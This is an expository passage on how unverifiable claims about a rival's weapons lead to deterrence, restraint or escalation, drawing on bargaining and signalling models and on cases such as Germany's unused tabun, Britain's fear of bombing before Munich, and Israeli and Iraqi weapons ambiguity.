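# Deterrence and restraint when claims about a rival's weapons or AI cannot be verified

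## Why rivals cannot simply tell each other what weapons they have

Military rivals plan around each other's weapons, but they cannot check much of what they believe about them. A government can photograph a rival's territory from orbit, recruit spies, or listen to the rival's public statements. Listening is the cheapest of these methods and the least reliable. Since the early Cold War, political scientists and economists have studied when unverified beliefs about a rival lead a government to hold back, build up arms, or attack. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, because developers use models internally that no outsider can test.

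A capability claim is a statement or hint, by a rival or a third party, about what weapons or systems the rival has, such as a general's boast about a new missile or a defector's story about a hidden laboratory. Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them expect to lose more than they gain, as when a government drops a planned invasion because it expects to lose its own capital city in return. Restraint is broader and means not using, building or releasing something despite being able to, as when a country has the reactors and engineers for a bomb but doesn't build one. Fear of a rival is one reason for restraint, and expense, law or reputation may be others.

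Some claims about weapons are better backed than others. Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and that nobody can check, so a liar can send it too. A country can issue the same press release announcing ten warheads whether it has ten or none. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, adds that cheap talk does not bind the speaker to anything. A costly signal is an act that a bluffer would find too expensive to imitate, such as mobilising an army over a border dispute. Hard information is evidence that the receiver can check, such as a report by inspectors who have opened a bunker and counted the warheads. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, distinguish hard information, such as whether a country has a weapon, from soft information that inspectors cannot check, such as what its leader would do with it.

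### Bargaining with something to hide

War destroys things that both sides value, so both governments would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement the war ends in. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that any theory of war between rational leaders has to explain why they fail to do so.

His illustration has two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split or fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose that state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and that war would bring losses worth a to A and b to B, as shares of what is at stake. A prefers peace if it gets more than p − a, and B prefers peace if A gets less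 than p + b. The range of deals that both prefer to war has width a + b, which is always more than zero.

Disagreement about who would win can eliminate that room for a deal. If both players are certain they will win, each values the fight at $80 and will accept nothing less, but $100 is not enough to give both of them $80. At these costs, bargaining also fails if both players put their own chances of winning above 70%, because each will then hold out for more than half.

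Two rational governments that each expect to win a war against the other should suspect that at least one of them is wrong, because their chances of winning cannot add up to more than one. They could look for the error by sharing what they know, but they are also bargaining with each other. A government that looks strong gets a better deal, so a weak one has reason to exaggerate. A strong one may have reason to hide its strength, because a rival can prepare for what it knows about.

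Fearon works out what this does to a bare announcement. Suppose A would demand less after hearing B declare that it is strong and ready to fight. Then B does best to declare it whether or not it is true. A knows this and learns nothing. In the model A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is exactly what it would have been had B kept quiet. (The result leaves aside cases where A picks its demand at random.)

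When states expect each other to bluff, they also discount honest statements. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, which turned out to be true. But the warning did little to change minds in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

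How much talk can convey depends on how far the interests of speaker and listener overlap. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that free communication generally produces good outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe it. In Farrell's example, a market has room for only one firm. Each firm wants to be the one that enters, but neither wants both to enter, and talk sometimes helps them coordinate. At the other extreme, as Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, a speaker who wants the same action from the listener whatever the truth is cannot inform the listener at all. Baliga applied that condition to nuclear arms in an exchange on the blog post *Cheap talk and nukes* (2010). A country that would rather its rival did not arm, whether it is rapacious or conciliatory, will always send the message that makes arming least likely, so the message conveys no information.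 The post's author still thought that the analysis did not hold for nuclear weapons. The condition is strict, and a state that would welcome its rival's weapons against some common enemy does not meet it.

The warning of 1914 concerned Russia's will to fight. Fearon's example for military strength is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. His estimate was better informed, because Japanese intelligence had a clear picture of Russian forces in north-east Asia, and Japan's leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved an army that outsiders had hardly seen fight. They repeatedly offered compromises but got no real concessions on Korea or Manchuria. Yet they could not simply tell the Russians they were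 mistaken. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and a convincing account of how Japan meant to win would have given away the plan. Fearon concedes that nobody had yet worked out the formal theory for hidden strength, so his argument here relies more on history than on mathematics.

A government can convince a rival by its actions when its announcements are not believed. Fearon's list of costly signals includes building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, and making public commitments that would hurt a leader at home if they proved false. But a signal is informative only if something deters bluffers from sending it, and that is often the danger of war. A government may therefore have to run a real risk of the war it wants to avoid in order to convince its rival that it would fight.

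How much this explains is disputed. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, accepts his conditions as necessary for war but not as sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. That seems fair, since rivals constantly keep secrets and bluff, mostly without fighting. Fearon's argument explains why they stay ignorant of each other's weapons better than it predicts which crisis will lead to war.

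### Deterrence acts on what the rival believes

If talking cannot settle what weapons a rival has, governments act on what they believe it has. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1983), the political scientist Robert Jervis divides the threat of punishment into two estimates: how much harm the other side could do, and how likely it is to do it. The people the threat is meant to stop make both estimates, and either can be too high or too low.

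A false belief can deter. Jervis uses the term "self-deterrence" for cases where leaders hold back because they fear a danger they have largely imagined. His main example is the British expectation in the 1930s that German bombers would wipe out London at the start of a war. Michaels (2024), in *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, finds the line between this and ordinary deterrence blurry, since the German air force was real and the British only exaggerated the threat it posed. Michaels broadens the term to cover fear of any consequence that the adversary has not threatened, such as a long occupation or the anger of allies.

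Real strength can also fail to deter. Japan's leaders had no doubt in 1941 that the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor. Many expected it to fight a limited war, do badly, and settle on terms that left Japan in control of East Asia. They misjudged how much of its power the United States would use. Jervis thinks that American leaders made matters worse by assuming that their own intentions were obvious and that Japan could live with the status quo. Japan's leaders saw the alternative to war as the steady loss of what they already held.

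More evidence does not reliably correct such errors. Jervis argues that people fit new information to what they already think and then count it as further confirmation.

### Two calculations

A belief can change what a government does long before it becomes a certainty. Take a state that is considering an attack on a rival who may or may not be armed. Attacking an unarmed rival gains it 10, attacking an armed one loses it 40, and leaving the rival alone brings 0. If q is the probability it assigns to the rival's being armed, the attack is worth

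10 × (1 − q) − 40 × q = 10 − 50q.

That falls below zero once q passes 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, and the state is then deterred. The rival can deter an attack even without a weapon, as long as it keeps the attacker's estimate above 20%. Deterring an attacker by leaving open whether one has a weapon is called deterrence by doubt. This example simplifies the payoffs in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

Suppose a state fears that its rival will become stronger. If it strikes now, it loses 15 but ends the danger. Waiting leads to a loss of 100 later if the rival is arming, and no loss otherwise. If q is the probability that the rival is arming, the average loss from waiting is 100q, so the state attacks once q exceeds 15%. This is a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

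*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) calls this kind of threshold the "critical risk". Ellsberg was writing about nuclear war, and his q was the chance that the other side would strike first, but the arithmetic is the same. He used it to argue against a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. The missiles would add little to America's power to retaliate, because a surprise attack could destroy them, but they would make an American first strike much more damaging, and so make the Soviet Union easier to provoke. In the numbers above, this is like raising the loss from waiting from 100 to 150, which lowers the threshold from 15% to 10%.

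When both states make an estimate of 10%, the state considering an attack on a weak rival attacks and the state that fears a future rival waits, but at 25% the first waits and the second attacks.

The difference comes from how much harm an armed rival does if left alone. The first calculation assumed it does none. If the harm is d instead, and an attack would remove the weapons, the threshold becomes 10/(50 − d). With d at 30, the attacker holds back only if it puts the chance that its rival is armed above 50%. With d at 40, no degree of doubt deters it, because an armed rival does as much harm when left alone as when attacked. Once d is above 50, each new sign of weapons makes attacking more attractive.

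Published models differ on whether an attacker wants to strike an armed rival or an unarmed one. Baliga and Sjöström's opportunistic attacker, when it believes its rival is an ordinary state, wants to strike only if that rival is unarmed. In Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, the strong state wants to strike only if its rival has the weapon. Both papers use Saddam Hussein's Iraq as an illustration, which suggests how much depends on payoffs that no outsider can observe.

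A declining state may attack a rising rival even when neither side has any secrets. The rival could offer concessions to avert the attack, but Fearon argues that it cannot bind itself to honour them once it is strong. The declining state therefore fights to escape the peace it would have to accept later. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) adds uncertainty about whether a state is arming. In its model, when everyone can see military investments, the threat of preventive war deters them and peace holds. When a state might arm undetected, it is tempted to try, and its adversary may strike without conclusive evidence that it has done so.

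No government knows q to the nearest five percentage points. Jervis cites experiments in which people gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer, but only about 75% of the ranges did. Leaders may similarly act as if they can tell a 10% chance from a 25% one when they cannot.

### True and false beliefs, restraint and escalation

Both true and false beliefs about a rival's capabilities have led to restraint in some cases and to escalation (an arms build-up or an attack) in others.

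| | Restraint | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| **True belief** | Both sides keeping poison gas off enemy cities in the First World War | Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 |
| **False belief** | British caution towards Germany in the 1930s | The invasion of Iraq in 2003 |

The gas case is the least certain of the four. Michaels finds that governments feared both retaliation in kind and driving neutral countries to the other side, but does not try to determine which fear mattered more.

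## Restraint from overestimating a rival: nerve gas and the fear of bombing

Germany never used tabun on the battlefield in the Second World War, although its enemies did not know the weapon existed. Tabun was the first of the nerve agents, poisons that disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles and can kill within minutes. A German chemist discovered it in 1936 while looking for new pesticides. According to an often repeated story, Hitler decided against using it because an adviser from the chemical industry told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably knew about it too. Conscience is a poor explanation for his restraint, since his government was murdering Jews with gas in its death camps.

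### The conference of 15 May 1943

The adviser was Otto Ambros, a director of the chemical company IG Farben, which had about 90% of Germany's poison-gas capacity by the end of 1942. After the war an American court tried him and other Farben managers. His testimony, in the records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, is the main source for what happened.

Ambros told the court that a telegram had summoned him to Berlin and he was then flown to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Gas was the last item on the agenda and took an hour. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and a colleague reported on the general situation. Ambros then presented a table showing how much gas the General Staff wanted, how much the factories were making, and how much was in stock. For most types, Germany had less than half of what the General Staff required. This disappointed Hitler, who asked what the other side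 was doing.

Ambros began with mustard gas, a blistering agent from the First World War. Countries with plenty of the raw material ethylene could perhaps make more of it than Germany. Hitler accepted this, but said that Germany had a special gas, tabun, and that "in this we have a monopoly". Ambros replied that he had good reason to assume that tabun was known abroad. He said it had been publicised as early as 1902 and that there was a patent on sarin, a related nerve agent. He was also convinced that if Germany used these gases, other countries could soon copy them and make far more.

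Ambros was wrong about what foreign governments already knew. His forecast that they could catch up was more reasonable, because a gas attack would have left samples for Allied chemists to analyse, and the United States had a much larger chemical industry.

The Allies had large stocks of older gases. In August 1944, Britain held 32,000 tons of mustard gas and phosgene, which attacks the lungs. *Inside the Third Reich* (Speer, 1970) cites a British estimate that this could poison 965 square miles, more than the area of Berlin, Hamburg, Cologne, Essen, Frankfurt and Kassel combined. The United States raised the budget of its Chemical Warfare Service from $2 million in 1940 to more than $1 billion in 1942, according to *Weapons of Fear*, The Wilson Quarterly's review of Jonathan Tucker's history *War of Nerves*. Neither country had a nerve agent, and Allied intelligence missed the German ones.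 HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* reports that Germany accumulated 7,000 tons of shells and bombs filled with tabun.

### Testing Ambros's story

Ambros had a reason to tell this story, because he was on trial and it credited him with talking Hitler out of using nerve gas. HistoryNet attributes the exchange to Speer's memoirs, which would make Speer a second witness, but the words it quotes are from Ambros's testimony.

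The judges of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal wrote that he "may be credited with having participated in dissuading Hitler", in a passage that otherwise describes how much poison gas his company had helped to produce. The word "participated" leaves open whether other people and other arguments also played a part. The court still sentenced him to eight years in prison for Farben's use of slave labour.

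Speer, whom Ambros placed at the conference, explained German restraint differently when an American prosecutor questioned him in June 1946. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* records him saying that no one in the military favoured gas warfare. He said officers thought it "utterly insane" because the Allies controlled the air and would bring catastrophe on unprotected German cities. His own main reason, he said, was to avoid crimes that others could hold against the German people after a defeat. He did not mention Allied nerve gas. Speer was a defendant with a reputation to save, but a fear of Allied nerve gas, though mistaken, would have helped his case as much as the real threat from the air, so he had no evident motive to leave it out.

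Speer's memoir also describes the autumn of 1944, when Robert Ley, the head of the Nazi labour organisation and a chemist by training, was begging for tabun to be used while there was still time. Speer writes that Hitler had always rejected gas warfare, but now hinted to his generals that gas might stop the Soviet advance. Hitler speculated that Britain and the United States would accept its use in the east because they too wanted the Russians stopped. No one spoke up in agreement, and he dropped the subject. Even if Ambros had convinced him in 1943 that tabun was no longer a German secret, he still considered using it some 17 months later.

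According to the Wilson Quarterly's summary, Tucker attributes Hitler's restraint to fear of Allied retaliation, which Hitler could have felt without wrongly believing that the Allies had nerve agents. However, *Toxic*, Chemistry World's review of a more recent history, reports that IG Farben executives wrongly advised Hitler that the Allies would have similar substances.

The chemist Frank Dinan made the most thorough check of what Ambros had said. He searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no reference to tabun. He adds that the German patent was secret, which Ambros must have known as a member of Farben's board, and concludes that Ambros misled Hitler on purpose. Dinan's search is good evidence that the statement was false, but weaker evidence that Ambros knew it was. Ambros told the court that he worked on poison gas because he was an ethylene chemist. That made him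 an expert on mustard gas but not necessarily on nerve agents, so he could have been repeating someone else's error.

Some separate evidence that German officials feared unknown Allied gases comes from the defence of Karl Brandt, the doctor whom Hitler put in charge of protection against gas. According to a statement in another Nuernberg Military Tribunal case, captured Soviet gas masks caused "the greatest alarm" because they withstood far stronger concentrations of gas than German masks did. German officials inferred that Soviet scientists had developed new chemical weapons. This too is testimony for a defendant, but it does not depend on Ambros. The inference was poor, because an army may issue good masks to protect its soldiers from known gases.

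### Other reasons not to use gas

Germany had already fought for more than three years without using gas when Ambros spoke to Hitler. Michaels points out that Germany did not use it against Poland, Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands, Greece or Yugoslavia, although none of them was likely to retaliate with gas. A belief that Hitler acquired in 1943 cannot explain this earlier restraint. Michaels suggests that gas may have offered no military advantage, that Hitler and his generals had bad memories of it from the First World War, or that they feared hostile opinion abroad and a chemical arms race.

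In May 1942, Churchill explicitly threatened retaliation, announcing that if Germany used gas on the Soviet Union, Britain would use its growing air superiority to spread gas warfare "far and wide" against military targets in Germany. He seems to have meant it. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* recounts that in February 1943 he wrote to his chiefs of staff that Britain would retaliate by "drenching the German cities with gas". German leaders could see British bombers over their cities, though they could not read his private notes.

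Those cities were poorly protected. According to the figures in Brandt's defence, Germany had made enough gas masks for only about 32% of the civilians who were supposed to get one, and for about 7% of infants. It had also lost perhaps 15 million masks to air raids, bad storage and other causes.

It is less clear that the Allies were ahead in gas itself. According to Speer, Germany made 3,100 tons of mustard gas and 1,000 tons of tabun a month before the Allies bombed its chemical industry in the summer of 1944. At that rate, just over ten months' output of mustard gas would equal Britain's whole stock of mustard gas and phosgene. Speer concluded that German stocks must have been larger than British ones. His comparison leaves out American stocks, and it is hard to reconcile with Ambros's table of shortages, although an army can have a large stock and still want twice as much. The Allied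 lead in aircraft is much better established, and it mattered more because gas threatens cities only if it can be delivered to them.

Using gas would also have caused problems for the German army, which moved supplies by horse and would have had to protect the horses as well as the men. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, pointed to this dependence on horses after the war, and The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* repeats his explanation. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (2000), adds that many of the newest gases were not ready to deliver when the war began. Early victories with ordinary weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials then made gas a lower priority.

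Legro (1994) proposed a more general explanation in an earlier article, *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*. Armed forces share beliefs about the right way to fight, and this culture affects how they respond when someone accidentally breaks a rule of war. German doctrine relied on fast armoured attacks and gave local commanders a lot of freedom. Gas clogged supply lines and needed central control, so German officers disliked it and looked for reasons not to respond to its use.

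When Polish troops defending a bridge used mustard gas in 1939, killing several Germans, the German military assumed the Polish high command had not ordered it. The German army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, then stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941, German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard-gas wounds, but the Germans decided there was too little objective evidence and largely ignored the reports.

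The Allies behaved similarly. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian harbour of Bari that was carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs. The raid and the escaping gas killed some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers. The Allies tried to cover it up, and when that failed they prepared a statement saying they would not use gas first. In August 1940, by contrast, twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people, and Britain sent about 100 bombers towards Berlin in reply. Legro argues that Britain reacted differently because the Royal Air Force believed in winning wars by bombing, while no British service wanted to fight with gas.

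He compares seven episodes of submarine, air and gas warfare. By his scoring, culture predicts the outcome of all seven, and none of three rival theories predicts more than three. But his article is about accidents, and he sets aside deliberate decisions to break a limit, such as the one Hitler faced over tabun. Fear of retaliation would also explain much of this behaviour. Halder seems to have worried about starting a gas war, and in 1942 the British ignored Japan's use of gas in China partly because India was vulnerable to gas attack. The better evidence for culture comes from 1944, when India was no longer at risk but British commanders still refused to accept reports of Japanese gas attacks.

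### How much the false belief could add

Suppose using tabun would have brought Germany a benefit G, retaliation with mustard gas and phosgene would have done it harm M, and Allied nerve gas would have added further harm N. If Hitler knew that only Germany had nerve gas, he would use tabun when G was greater than M. If he was sure the Allies had it too, he would use tabun only when G was greater than M + N. The false belief that the Allies had nerve gas therefore changes his decision only when G lies between M and M + N.

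The officers whom Speer described already thought that M was greater than G, so the mistake made no difference to them. It could have mattered to Ley, the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels and Hitler's secretary Martin Bormann, who wanted to use gas, but they did not make the decision. Ambros's impression was that Hitler did not want to use gas.

The belief was most likely to matter after the Normandy landings of June 1944, when half a million Allied soldiers were crowded onto a narrow beachhead. A gas that German officials thought no mask could stop would have been most valuable there. But by then Allied bombers could reach almost any German city, so M had risen too. The false belief probably strengthened a decision Hitler would have made anyway.

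Britain also held back, but it underestimated its rival. *Preparing for Poison Warfare* argues that historians have underrated how close the Allies came to using gas. In the summer of 1944, Churchill asked for a report on Britain's ability to wage a gas war. His chiefs of staff opposed using gas, and Legro finds that they did not want to give up bomber space for it. They did not know that Germany could have replied with tabun, which it had kept secret, so tabun did nothing to deter a British attack.

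### Britain and the knock-out blow

In the 1930s British planners feared a "knock-out blow", an opening air attack heavy enough to force Britain to surrender. In March 1935 Hitler told two visiting British ministers that his air force had caught up with Britain's. The fear grew from then on, according to Weapons and Warfare. By October 1936 Britain's joint planners were convinced that Germany would try to win quickly and that its first attacks would be "designed as knock-out blows".

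British estimates of the danger from German bombing rose steeply in the 1930s. The historian Ferguson reports that in 1934 the Royal Air Force expected Germany to drop up to 150 tons of bombs a day on England if it first occupied the Low Countries. The estimate was 600 tons a day by 1936 and 700 by 1939, with a possible 3,500 tons on the first day.

The German air force of 1938 could not have done anything like this. Its bases were in Germany, far from the Channel, and its only bombers were obsolete twin-engined ones. An officer on the staff of its Second Air Force thought it could inflict no more than pinpricks on Britain, according to an article for the International Churchill Society. Even in 1941, when it flew from captured airfields in France and Belgium, its heaviest raids on London dropped only about 1,000 tons in a night. Dropping 3,500 tons on the first day would have required a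 force closer to the Allied heavy bomber fleets of later in the war, which by Speer's account could drop more than 8,000 tons in one combined attack.

British planners also misjudged how Germany meant to use its bombers. Legro finds that even in July 1940, when it was clear that Britain would fight on, the German air force had orders to defeat the Royal Air Force and then support an invasion, and to bomb civilians only in retaliation.

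Public rumours were even wilder. During the Czech crisis of 1938, reports credited Germany with 10,000 aircraft and production of 3,000 to 4,000 a month, according to *German Air Force*, a newspaper article published a year later. For comparison, Speer's ministry produced 2,305 fighters in July 1944, after years of war. German secrecy made such claims hard to check. Germany treated sending information about its air force abroad as a form of treason, according to *The German Air Force*, an independent estimate from the period.

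### Munich and after

At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Hitler take the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Fear of bombers, Jervis's main example of self-deterrence, very probably influenced this decision. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the Cabinet that he had flown home over London and imagined a German bomber on the same course. He did not think Britain could justify going to war to prevent a later one.

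But it is hard to say how much the exaggeration mattered, because Britain also had sound reasons for caution. Its army was small, it had few modern fighters, and much of the public wanted peace. The theory of the knock-out blow also had critics at the time. Airminded's *Monday, 19 September 1938*, a survey of that day's British newspapers, includes a writer who argued that the new Hurricane and Spitfire fighters had restored the advantage to the defence, and that the bombing of cities in Spain and China did not support the theory that bombing could break a nation's morale. Ministers could have read these arguments in the press less than two weeks before the Munich agreement.

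Chamberlain's defenders say he was buying time to rearm. Critics reply that Germany's strength was growing faster than Britain's, so the delay did not clearly help. In 1953 a retired air marshal, Sir Robert Saundby, defended Chamberlain in a newspaper dispute summarised in *Britain’s 1939 Defences*, saying that Britain and Germany had produced roughly equal numbers of aircraft between Munich and the invasion of France. If he was right, the delay may have been sensible even though the estimates behind it were wrong. But Ferguson thinks Chamberlain and his predecessor, Stanley Baldwin, failed altogether to find an effective answer to the German threat.

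Hitler was cautious about his air force too. Its lack of readiness was one reason he negotiated at Munich instead of forcing a war. Britain held back partly because it overestimated German strength.

British restraint lasted about 11 months. After Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, Britain promised to defend Poland, and it declared war on 3 September. By then newspapers had become more sceptical about German air strength, but the Royal Air Force's estimates had kept rising, so Britain went to war expecting a worse attack than it had feared in earlier years. It still overestimated the German air force, but it now expected to lose more by leaving Germany alone, and this changed the deterrence threshold.

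The fear of bombing continued to limit how Britain fought. In May 1940 Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Britain was weaker in the air. By July he was calling for a devastating bomber offensive against Germany, and Britain began bombing Berlin in August.

### What could have corrected each belief

Before the war, Britain could test parts of its belief by studying the results of bombing in Spain and China, measuring the speed of its own fighters, and working out how far German bombers could fly from German bases. None of this settled the matter, because nobody had seen a full air attack on a large modern capital. That test came with the German raids of 1940 and 1941, which killed tens of thousands of people but did not make Britain surrender. The result came too late to affect the decision at Munich in 1938.

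Hitler had far fewer ways to check what Ambros told him. Foreign chemists would have published nothing about tabun whether they had never heard of it or their governments had made it secret. The Allies did not know that tabun existed, so they could not correct the mistake, and they would have had no reason to if they had known. An attack with tabun would have shown whether the Allies could answer in kind, but the belief that they could was a reason not to attack. By contrast, German leaders saw fresh evidence of Allied air power whenever bombers reached their cities.

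## Deliberate ambiguity about weapons: Israel, Iraq and Iran

Some governments deliberately keep their rivals guessing about their weapons, unlike the Allies, who did nothing to make Hitler think they had nerve gas. Israel has refused for more than half a century to say whether it has nuclear weapons. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but still obstructed inspectors through much of the 1990s, and the United States invaded it in 2003.

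### Why a weak state might refuse inspections

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a big power with advanced weapons faces a small power that starts without them. The small power can fund a weapons programme, which may fail. The big power must decide whether to attack without knowing whether the small power has tried to build weapons or succeeded. Inspections in the model cost little and are never wrong, so a small power that refuses them must have a reason other than expense or fear of mistakes.

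Let a be what the big power gains by attacking an unarmed rival, c the extra losses from attacking an armed one, and d the harm it expects from leaving an armed one alone. If a is below zero, the big power is a dove and prefers peace. If a is above c − d, it is a hawk and would attack even an armed rival. If a is between zero and c − d, it is an opportunist and would attack an unarmed rival but not an armed one. Only the big power knows its own type.

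The small power is also one of two types, normal or "crazy". A crazy one might pass its weapons to terrorists, so it does far more harm than a normal one if left alone with them. Inspectors can find weapons but cannot tell which type the small power is.

The game begins with cheap talk from the big power. The small power then decides whether to pay for a programme, and privately learns whether it has worked. The small power next admits or refuses inspectors, and the big power then attacks or holds back.

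Baliga and Sjöström show that when inspections are cheap enough, the outcome is always one of three equilibria, combinations of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own. In the full-disclosure equilibrium, the small power admits inspectors if it has weapons, so the big power takes a refusal as proof that the small power has none. An opportunistic big power attacks only if the small power is unarmed. This makes weapons so useful that the small power always tries to get them.

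Under full ambiguity, the small power never admits inspectors. If it is unarmed, it does not want opportunists to find out, and if it is armed, it does not want to look crazy. A crazy small power places a higher value on keeping its weapons in peacetime, so it has more to gain by showing them to deter an attack. The big power would therefore take any disclosure as a sign that the small power is crazy. A North Korean vice minister once gave visiting American scientists a related reason for staying vague. If they reported back that his country already had nuclear weapons, he said, the United States might act against it.

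Secret weapons help their owner in a war, but they cannot deter an attacker who does not know about them, so the small power has less reason to build them.

### A worked example

Suppose the big power is a hawk with probability 10%, an opportunist with probability 40% and a dove with probability 50%. If attacked, the small power loses 10 if it is unarmed and 6 if it is armed. A weapons programme succeeds half the time.

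Under disclosure, both hawks and opportunists attack an unarmed small power, so it expects to lose 0.5 × 10 = 5. Only hawks attack an armed one, so it expects to lose 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The programme is therefore worth 0.5 × (5 − 0.6) = 2.2.

Suppose that under ambiguity the big power expects its rival to be unarmed. Hawks and opportunists will then attack whether or not the small power has armed. Weapons only reduce the small power's loss from the attack, by 4, so the programme is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.0. If the programme costs 1.5, the small power arms under disclosure but not under ambiguity, and the big power's expectation is correct.

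Every type of big power gains from ambiguity here. Hawks and opportunists avoid fighting an armed rival, and doves avoid living next to one. The small power does worse, with an expected loss of 5 under ambiguity and 4.3 under disclosure. The 4.3 consists of 1.5 for the programme, 2.5 for the risk of attack if the programme fails and 0.3 for that risk if it succeeds.

This example simplifies the model. A cost of 1.5 is above the range Baliga and Sjöström study, which ends at or just below 1.0 with these numbers. At that cost, there is also no deterrence by doubt, because the big power is sure its rival is unarmed.

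When the programme is cheaper, the big power can't be sure whether the small power is armed. At a cost of 0.8, the small power would start arming if the big power were sure it was unarmed. But if it armed every time, so many opportunists would hold back that the programme wouldn't be worth its cost. In equilibrium, the small power arms some of the time, and the opportunists with the least to gain hold back. The table below assumes that crazy small powers are very rare and that opportunists' gains are spread evenly.

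| Cost of programme | How often the small power arms under ambiguity | Chance of attack under ambiguity | Small power's expected loss under ambiguity | Small power's expected loss under disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Never | 50% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | Half the time | 40% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | Always | 30% | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Under disclosure, the small power arms at all three costs, and the chance of attack is always 30%. At costs of 1.5 and 0.8, ambiguity therefore leads to fewer weapons but more attacks. At 0.4, ambiguity does not reduce arming, but the small power still prefers it because the big power can no longer tell when the programme has failed.

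Hawks and doves never lose from ambiguity, because inspectors' findings would not change what they do. Opportunists would act on the findings, so they prefer ambiguity only if it reduces arming enough to make up for the times they attack or spare the wrong rival.

A third equilibrium, with mixed inspections, is possible because opportunists want a different response from the small power than hawks and doves do. If every type wanted the same response, cheap talk would convey nothing. Opportunists in the middle of the range send a tough message, in effect demanding inspections. The small power then always tries to arm, and shows its weapons if it gets them. Hawks, doves and the opportunists closest to them send a conciliatory message, after which the small power arms only some of the time and keeps inspectors out. This equilibrium exists only if hawks are not too common compared with doves,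 because otherwise the small power would always try to arm after a conciliatory message too.

So in this model a demand for inspections leads to more arming. That result depends on the big power being unable to promise credibly not to attack a rival it has found to be unarmed. If it could, the small power could disarm openly. The model also has only two players, and the small power faces no penalty for turning inspectors away, whereas Iraq had several enemies and sanctions were ruining its economy.

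### Israel's nuclear ambiguity

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and it has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states accept inspections of their nuclear sites. Baliga and Sjöström quote a description of this ambiguity as a way to create a deterrent without making it explicit, because an openly declared arsenal could invite sanctions or encourage a regional arms race.

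Few governments doubt that Israel has nuclear weapons. In 1986 a technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside the Dimona nuclear complex, and outsiders have treated Israel as a nuclear power ever since. Israel's policy of deliberate ambiguity still spares other governments from having to respond officially. The United States has gone along with it since 1969, when President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding.

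It is hard to say how much Israel's nuclear arsenal has deterred its enemies. In 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in territory that Israel had occupied. In 1991 Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads, although it had chemical ones. Saddam Hussein may have feared a nuclear reply from Israel, but he had just as much reason to fear one from the United States. Israel's policy of ambiguity has probably lasted because the United States, the strongest outside power, accepts it and no enemy could be confident of destroying the arsenal, whereas Iraq had neither advantage.

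### Iraq destroys its weapons in secret

The fullest account of Saddam's thinking is the 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion and questioned captured officials. It is often called the Duelfer report, after the group's head, Charles Duelfer. One section, *Regime Strategic Intent*, covers what Saddam wanted the weapons for.

Saddam thought his weapons had saved him several times. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the war of 1980–88, that missile attacks on Tehran had broken Iran's will, and that his weapons had kept the American-led coalition from going further than freeing Kuwait in 1991. In a recording from January 1991, he orders officials to prepare germ and chemical warheads, with Riyadh as one target. He planned for someone else to give the order to fire if he could not communicate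 it himself.

In April 1991, after the war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, was to check compliance with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Iraq declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons but tried to hide its nuclear and biological programmes. Saddam expected sanctions to last three years at most, so he thought it worth making small concessions and waiting.

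The inspectors were more thorough than Saddam had expected. In July 1991 he ordered his son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who ran the weapons industry, to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. Iraq did not document the destruction properly, so it later had no good way to prove the weapons were gone. Amir al-Sa'adi, one of Saddam's advisers, thought the decision had hurt Iraq as badly as the invasion of Kuwait.

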